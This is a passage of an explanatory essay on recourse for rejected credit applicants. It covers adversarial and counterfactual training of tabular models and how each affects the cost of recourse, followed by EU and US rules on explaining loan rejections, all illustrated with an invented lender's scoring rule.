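Their formula for Δ weakens the bound further. It multiplies the number of training epochs by the learning rate and by the sum of |x| and ε√d, where d is the number of features. At a radius of 0 the two models are identical, yet Δ isn't zero. For the applicant's record, 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01 give Δ = 3.6 at that radius, which is more than the length of w, so the bound is uninformative. Raising the radius to 0.1 adds only 0.17.

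Another theorem gives a condition under which recourse is at least as likely to be valid for the ordinary model as for the adversarially trained one. Its proof derives the condition from the conclusion, so it doesn't show that the condition is sufficient.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that future methods could let people choose a less robust model in return for recourse that requires smaller changes. It is hard to see how a lender could offer this choice, because it bears the losses from a model that is easier to fool, and fraudulent applicants would also choose the less robust model.

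### A separate radius for each case

Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, accept that training with a fixed radius raises recourse costs. If a model resists every change up to size ε, nobody it rejects can get approved with a change smaller than ε. But past cases lie at different distances from the other class, and a fixed radius treats people who nearly qualified the same as people who were far from qualifying. Suppose a past borrower defaulted with an income of 44,000 euros, two loans and no pets. Her score was −0.2, and a change of 0.04 to every feature would have got her approved. Training at a radius of 0.1 pushes the boundary away from her and from everyone else who nearly qualified.

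Two alternatives from image research have been tested. Instance-adaptive training (AAT) gives each training case its own attack radius, which grows by a constant when an attack at that radius fails and shrinks when it succeeds. Max-margin training (MMA) increases the distance between the decision boundary and each correctly classified case, up to a set maximum, and uses an ordinary loss for misclassified cases.

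For each of three datasets, they trained seven networks: an ordinary one, one with each adaptive method, and four with fixed radii of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. The datasets were Adult without its categorical columns, HELOC with 9,871 applications, and Give Me Some Credit, where the task is to predict default among 150,000 borrowers. They generated recourse for 1,000 rejected people using Growing Spheres, C-CHVAE and Wachter's method.

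| | Fixed radius | AAT | MMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered records | Fell with the radius on Adult and HELOC | Fell about as much as with a fixed radius of 0.05 to 0.1 | Much the same as ordinary training |
| Resistance to attack | Highest within the training radius, then dropped sharply | Declined more gradually | Moderate and steady |
| Recourse cost | Highest | Lower than with a fixed radius | Close to ordinary training |
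| Share of very cheap recourse (no feature changes by 0.05 or more) | Lowest | Higher | Close to ordinary training |

The accuracy row suggests that Krishna and colleagues' models in the earlier experiment were also less accurate at the larger radii.

With Growing Spheres, recourse from the adaptively trained models also ended closer to real members of the favourable class than recourse from fixed-radius models. This fits the geometry, because if a model keeps its boundary ε away from real approved people, someone who makes only the smallest change needed for approval ends up at least ε from any of them. Hardy and colleagues suggest that adaptive training produces more natural boundaries.

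MMA appears to improve robustness without raising the cost of recourse, a result Hardy and colleagues call unintuitive. Part of the explanation may be how they count attacks. An attack succeeds in their experiment if it changes the decision in either direction, but no applicant wants to turn an approval into a rejection. In Give Me Some Credit, 93% of people belong to the favourable class, so most of the attacks there were probably of this kind. A model can become more robust by this measure just by moving its boundary away from people it already approves, which doesn't make recourse harder for rejected applicants and may even make it easier. Protection against false approvals does raise the cost of recourse if attackers and honest applicants can change the same features and the same distance measures both, because a rejected person's lowest-cost attack then has exactly the same cost as their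 lowest-cost recourse.

Hardy and colleagues also argue, independently of their experiments, that recourse should truly move a person towards the wanted class. A change that only fools the model can harm people, so nobody should present it as recourse. If a lender sends an applicant a plan that leaves her no more likely to repay, following it puts both of them at long-term financial risk. On this view, the rise in average cost isn't regrettable when adversarial training makes such a plan unavailable. They add that in a table it isn't obvious which changes are true movements and which only fool the model. Their measure of closeness to the favourable class doesn't settle it, because a false pet entry can bring a record very close to that of a real borrower who repaid.

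### A robust model and robust recourse

A robust model keeps its decision when a record changes slightly. Robust recourse is advice that keeps working when something changes slightly. It leaves the lender's rule as it was and instead requires the applicant to make a larger change.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a bank that promises someone a loan if she raises her savings by a given amount. By the time she does, her working hours have dropped a little and the model still predicts that she will default. If the bank honours its promise, it may lose money and she may go bankrupt. If it doesn't, her effort is wasted. They conclude that the advice should allow for such changes from the start, and call it adversarially robust if it works for every record within a set distance of hers.

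Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an arbitrarily small error in the record can invalidate the lowest-cost recourse. This recourse stops at the decision boundary because going further would raise its cost, so any error in the wrong direction leaves the person on the rejected side. In their experiments on five datasets, changes of between a hundredth and a millionth of a standard deviation were enough to invalidate the advice. Advice for logistic regressions was the easiest to invalidate because the search found the exact minimum.

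For a linear model, robust recourse is ordinary recourse for the same score with a higher threshold, so any existing method can compute it. The earlier margin of 0.2, which lengthened the applicant's change from 1 to 1.2, is equivalent to raising the threshold by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If every feature may be off by 0.2 at the same time, the threshold rises by 0.2 × 5 = 1 and the distance becomes 1.33. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also let an error in one feature affect the features that depend on it. An applicant whose income drops unexpectedly will probably have less in savings too, so they count lower income with lower savings as more similar to her present record than lower income with higher savings.

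Adversarial training does not stop people from gaming the model. The applicant can still change the robust model's decision by declaring 3.6 pets, or four if the form accepts only whole numbers.

Robust recourse may not exist even if everyone has ordinary recourse. The random forest imagined earlier approved people with two loans and no pets only if they earned between 31,000 and 32,000 euros. An error of 1,000 euros in either direction would invalidate any advice to aim for that range, so a lender that insisted on robust advice would never give it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that robust recourse requires at least one record that the model approves robustly. If every feature can change and the causal relations are linear, one such record is enough for everybody, because all applicants can aim for it.

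So a model needs some robustness before robust advice is possible, but more robustness doesn't guarantee better advice. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues found that recourse from Wachter's method became less robust as the network became more robust. They don't explain why, but a fixed λ is one possible reason, since smaller weights then leave the advice further short of the boundary, as in the halved score above.

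Robust recourse puts the whole burden on the applicant. To move some of it to the lender, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues add two penalties during training. One discourages the model from curving sharply near real records, and the other discourages it from relying on features that people can't change. Errors in those features matter as much as errors in any others, but the applicant can only make up for them by changing other features. This training raised the share of people with robust recourse by up to 100%, usually at a similar or lower cost to them. Accuracy fell by up to 3% on two of the five datasets and didn't fall on the other three. Training on changeable features alone made robust recourse easier to find, but often led to poor predictions.

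They compare this with a method by Alexis Ross, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani that is nearly the reverse of adversarial training. It trains the model so that its decisions change easily, but only towards approval and only through features that people can change. They report that this made the cost of recourse very low, but that robust recourse was generally harder to find than with their own method.

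### When the model changes

The advice can also fail if the lender retrains its model. ROAR looks for advice that still works in the worst case when every weight may shift by up to some amount α. In a simplified version for the invented lender, suppose each weight and the constant may shift by up to 0.1. To be safe while keeping her two loans, the applicant must then earn 48,950 euros rather than 45,000. If she repays both loans instead, her score of 1 is already high enough, because the worst case would lower it by 0.4.

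Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari (2024), in *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, consider a lender that has an uncertain forecast of its next model, for instance that it will tighten its policy. If the applicant's lender expects only to raise the constant from 5 to 5.1, an income of 45,500 euros is enough. Their method balances how well the advice works if the forecast is right against how badly it works in the worst case. They prove that it finds the best advice for generalised linear models, while earlier algorithms could stop at a local optimum. In their experiments it returned several recourses that did better than ROAR's on both measures.

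Much of the extra cost comes from assuming that every weight can move against the applicant at once. Kayastha and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kyaw and co-authors, who found that limiting the total change more tightly can lower the cost of recourse. If the invented lender's weights and constant can move a combined straight-line distance of at most 0.1, the safe income drops to about 47,600 euros. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes work on random forests that instead requires the advice to remain valid, with a chosen probability, despite the randomness of retraining.

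### Training on counterfactuals

*Counterfactual Training*, by Patrick Altmeyer and three co-authors, uses counterfactuals during training and reports that this makes models more robust to attacks and, on average, lowers the cost of recourse. Each training round includes a search for counterfactuals against the current model. The finished counterfactuals serve as examples of what the model wrongly considers typical of the favourable class, and a penalty pushes the model to prefer real members of that class. The unfinished ones keep their original label and serve as adversarial examples, so the lender doesn't have to run a separate attack.

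The method can also protect a feature such as age, which applicants can't change. The penalty ignores age when it compares a counterfactual with a real approved person, so the model has to rely on other features to tell the classes apart. For a linear model with normally distributed features, the researchers prove that this makes the model relatively less sensitive to the protected feature. Applicants should then need smaller changes to their other features to get approved.

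They compared their networks with ordinarily trained ones, freezing age in the search for counterfactuals on the real tabular datasets.

| Dataset | Change in recourse cost | Sensitivity to age, ordinary training | Sensitivity to age, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −4% (not significant) | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| California housing | −44% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | +18% | 0.20 | 0.00 |
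| Give Me Some Credit | −66% | 0.16 | 0.71 |

Across all nine datasets, which include artificial data and handwritten digits, the cost of recourse fell by about 19% on average. This is the best evidence here that a network can be robust and still offer low-cost recourse, although the researchers compared their networks only with a deliberately weak baseline. The age explanation doesn't fit the two credit datasets, however. On the Taiwanese data the network stopped using age and the cost rose, while on Give Me Some Credit it relied on age more and the cost fell a lot. Altmeyer and his co-authors attribute the rise on the Taiwanese data to plausibility, because a counterfactual that resembles a real approved customer is usually further away than one that just crosses the boundary.

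### A burden, or routes that should not exist

Krishna and colleagues treat the added effort as a burden that applicants bear for the lender's security. Hardy and colleagues reply that some of the easy routes should never have been open. Leemann and colleagues found that adversarial training made recourse less adversarial, which supports the reply, but their finding rests on a simulated panel. The invented lender's choice to drop pets fits both views, since it adds 6% to an honest applicant's effort and closes a route that was worthless to the lender. If the lender had trained at a radius of 0.2 and lost home ownership as well, it would have shut out good borrowers without benefiting anyone.

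Neither average cost nor a validity score can distinguish these cases. That would require knowing whether people repay after following the low-cost recourse. Krishna and colleagues and Hardy and colleagues used existing datasets, in which nobody had followed any advice.

A lender could find out by training an ordinary model and a robust one on the same data and giving rejected applicants the ordinary model's advice. Some applicants who followed it would then be approved by the ordinary model but still rejected by the robust one. The lender would check that their changes were real, lend to them, and record how many repaid. If 90% repaid, which is the invented lender's standard, the extra effort required by the robust model would have been unnecessary. If 70% repaid, which was the applicant's chance of repaying without changing anything, the robust model's rejections would have been correct.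 Giving half the applicants the robust model's advice instead and comparing the two groups would produce a less clear result, because people who complete a harder task may be better risks to begin with.

A hundred such loans would be enough to tell 90% from 70%, since chance would move the result by only three to five points either way. The lender would need about a thousand to tell 90% from 87%. With the gains and losses assumed earlier, the first hundred would cost the lender nothing on average if the cheap advice was sound, and about 200 if it was not.

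## What lenders must disclose and what they may withhold

European and American law both require lenders to give some explanation for a rejection, but lenders and applicants disagree about how exact it should be.

Lenders argue that exact reasons tell people which entries to change. In the Kenyan experiment, disclosure did make the standard models less accurate. When a lender is less able to tell good borrowers from bad ones, it has to reject more people who would have repaid or charge everybody more, so gaming by some applicants harms honest ones. The rule may also be commercially valuable, and a competitor can recover a linear one from a single exact counterfactual. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, list both concerns among the reasons firms like explanations that name only a few features. They add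 that applicants would find an explanation covering every feature of a large model overwhelming.

Applicants and their advocates reply that people who don't understand a refusal can't correct an error in their record, object to an irrelevant factor, or work towards approval. Secrecy also protects bad rules, and the invented lender's rejected applicants might never learn that it counts their pets. Barocas and colleagues quote the legislative history of the American credit law, which promised that rejected applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient".

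### The right to an explanation in the European Union

Both arguments came up in an Austrian case about a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. When the data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, the company claimed a trade secret. The information it sent CK showed very good credit standing, and it had explained to her only that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

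An Austrian court found that the company had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and a court in Vienna then had to decide what the company should give CK. The Vienna court's expert wanted her to receive the data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. On this approach, the invented lender would have to disclose its formula, 2I − 2L + P − 5, and other applicants' scores.

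The Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the GDPR contains "a genuine right to an explanation". Wachter and colleagues had read the regulation in 2017 as containing no binding right of this kind. The right the court recognized covers decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that significantly affect the person, and its main purpose is to let the person contest them. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Giving her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the decision even when the calculation is complex.

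The Court also said that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court wrote that such information "could in particular be appropriate". This allows national courts to accept counterfactuals but does not oblige every lender to send them. The Court also didn't say that the variation must be the smallest one, one the person could achieve, or one that would make her likelier to pay, so a counterfactual that changes something unrelated to repayment seems to qualify.

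A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR precludes such a rule. The authority or court may still let the company withhold particular details, but the person should receive some information.

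The judgment does not mention gaming, so a lender worried about it would probably have to argue that its rule is a trade secret. Under EU law, a trade secret must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and have an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A linear rule that outsiders can work out from a few dozen decisions may not clearly meet that definition.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

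The GDPR right may not apply when a loan officer makes the real decision with a model's help. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, even if they are not fully automated. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person considers that these harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

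The start date of this right is open to argument. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*). It moved the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027 (AKOS, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*). In the Commission's proposal, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III (reproduced in William Fry, *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals*, 2025), and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Provisions that the Omnibus did not delay began to apply on 2 August 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so Article 86 has applied since then if the final text kept the proposal's scope.

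A lender could still object that Article 6, which makes the Annex III systems high-risk, is in the delayed part of the Act. On that view, no credit model is legally high-risk before December 2027, and nobody can use Article 86 until then. The objection is plausible, so rejected applicants have a stronger legal basis under the GDPR until a court settles the matter.

### Principal reasons in the United States

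In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the decision, whether a person or a model made it. The lender must notify them within 30 days of receiving a complete application, in an adverse action notice that gives the "principal reasons".

Neither the Act nor the regulation defines a principal reason precisely. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. This applies even if the factor's link to creditworthiness is unclear, as with "age of automobile", so a lender would have to disclose the number of pets if that were a principal reason. The comment adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help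 the applicant. Listing the key factors behind a credit score, which another law requires, is not enough. A lender also can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out.

However, the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" will do, without "too short". It can also choose how to select the reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and another compares them with the average among all applicants. Suppose the invented lender has these averages:

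| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just approved | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Open loans | −4 | −4 | −1 |
| Pets | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Compared with people who just passed, she is furthest behind on income (2 points), then pets (1 point). Compared with all applicants, she is furthest behind on loans (3 points), then income (2 points). A lender that gives two reasons could therefore cite "income and number of pets" or "open loans and income" for the same rejection, and both letters would comply. Barocas and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether firms use these methods.

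The main difference from a counterfactual is that neither method uses the decision boundary. A principal reason identifies where the applicant did worst, and a counterfactual identifies the easiest way to get approved. Barocas and colleagues regard the principal reason as closer to a justification and the counterfactual as practical guidance. The two can point to different features. American law allows lenders to consider age in certain scoring systems, and if an applicant lost the most points for her age, her notice would have to name it. A counterfactual search that holds age fixed would return a higher income instead, and she might never learn that her age had counted. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals could hide the influence of race in the same way.

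### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

The CFPB (2022) confirmed in a circular that lenders must give applicants specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders that they could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons did not match the real ones.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* page still listed them in June 2026. The Bureau explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but said it would not prioritise action against firms that departed from the guidance in the meantime.

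The withdrawal did not change the Act or the regulation. The Federal Reserve's version of Regulation B, which CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026, still contains the point about sample forms, that ticking the closest reason on the list is not enough if the lender used a different factor. Lenders with complex models must therefore still give accurate and specific reasons, though the Bureau is less likely to pursue them for vague ones.

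The Bureau amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists no changes to adverse action notices, but one of the changes it does list affects how applicants can use them. The regulation no longer recognises disparate impact, which allowed applicants to challenge a neutral criterion because of its effects on a protected group. If the pet question mainly excluded such a group, the notice would still reveal the question, but the applicant could no longer challenge it on that ground under Regulation B.

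### Assumptions behind both kinds of notice

Even an accurate notice may be poor advice. Barocas and colleagues argue that principal reasons and counterfactuals both rely on the assumption that changing a feature corresponds to a clear action. "Increase your income" might mean finding a better job, which resets the length of employment, or waiting for a raise, which lengthens it. Someone who waits may therefore need a smaller raise than the one stated in the notice. Notices also leave out what the applicant should not change. Suppose the invented applicant learns that she needs 15,000 euros more income, finds a job that pays it, and takes out a loan for a car to get there. Her record is now (4.5, 3, 0), her score is −2, and the lender rejects her again.

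How a lender scales unlike features affects both kinds of notice, so two lenders with different data could give the same person different advice. Neither lender's scale would reflect how hard the changes would be for her or what else matters in her life. For example, a person who wants a new job for its health insurance is unlikely to stay in the old one because a credit letter recommends longer employment.

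A model may not behave as people expect. If it favours people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more, an applicant given "length of employment" as a reason can't know whether hers was too short or too long. Lenders also set interest rates, so a lender could give a counterfactual for a loan at the rate that earns it the most. If that rate is high, the applicant learns nothing about how to qualify for a low one.

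To give better advice, a lender would have to learn about people's health, families and plans, which would invade their privacy. Barocas and colleagues suggest studying which paths to approval have worked for past applicants, and exploring a legal duty for lenders to explain decisions in the applicant's best interests. At a minimum, they want lenders to disclose how they generate explanations. This disclosure would tell the hypothetical applicant which comparison group produced her reasons, but not what to do about them.

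### Three forms of disclosure compared

Suppose the invented lender verifies income and loans but not pets. It could name the principal reasons for its decision, send one counterfactual with the income rounded up to the next 10,000 euros, or offer an online tool that gives a decision on any record the visitor enters.

| Form | What an honest applicant gets | What an attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| "Income and number of pets" | Two factors to question or check for errors, but no amounts | A field worth falsifying |
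| "With an income of 50,000 euros we would have approved you" | A route that works, though 5,000 euros longer than necessary | A rough threshold for a feature the lender checks |
| Unlimited queries | The result of any plan, such as 5,000 euros more and one loan fewer | The whole rule, and the exact lie that works |

The vaguest letter helps a fraudster more than the counterfactual does, because someone who knows only that pets count can claim five and raise the score from −3 to 2. The rounded counterfactual gives an honest applicant a target without mentioning pets. It does reveal a little about the model, and competitors could pool many such letters to infer its weights, but rounding would distort their estimates. Fraud depends mostly on whether the lender checks the feature the letter mentions, while copying depends more on how precise the letter is.

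However, a lender can't keep the pet question hidden by sending only the counterfactual. In the United States, that would omit a principal reason if the lender used the first comparison. In the European Union, an applicant must be able to understand which of her data the lender used, including her pets. A list of reasons alone would probably fall short there, because it doesn't explain how the data affected the result. A lender operating under both regimes would probably need to combine the two forms, which would let it withhold the weight it gives to pets but not the fact that they count. If this would lead too many applicants to lie about their pets, the lender should verify the answer or drop the question.

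Unlimited queries help honest applicants most, because applicants know better than the lender which changes they can manage. Barocas and colleagues mention that Credit Karma offers a credit score simulator, but they doubt that firms worried about gaming and intellectual property will allow much exploration. The worry is justified for the invented lender, because an applicant could find the lie in three attempts, with one, two and three pets, and could copy the whole rule in a few dozen.

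The lender could let visitors vary only income and loans. The applicant could still compare every honest plan open to her, while an attacker would learn that one loan counts as much as 10,000 euros of income but nothing about the weight on pets. Competitors could still easily copy the part of the rule that covers income and loans. That may be a small loss when the rule has two verified features and a fixed exchange rate between them, but a lender with a large model that took years to build would have more to protect.
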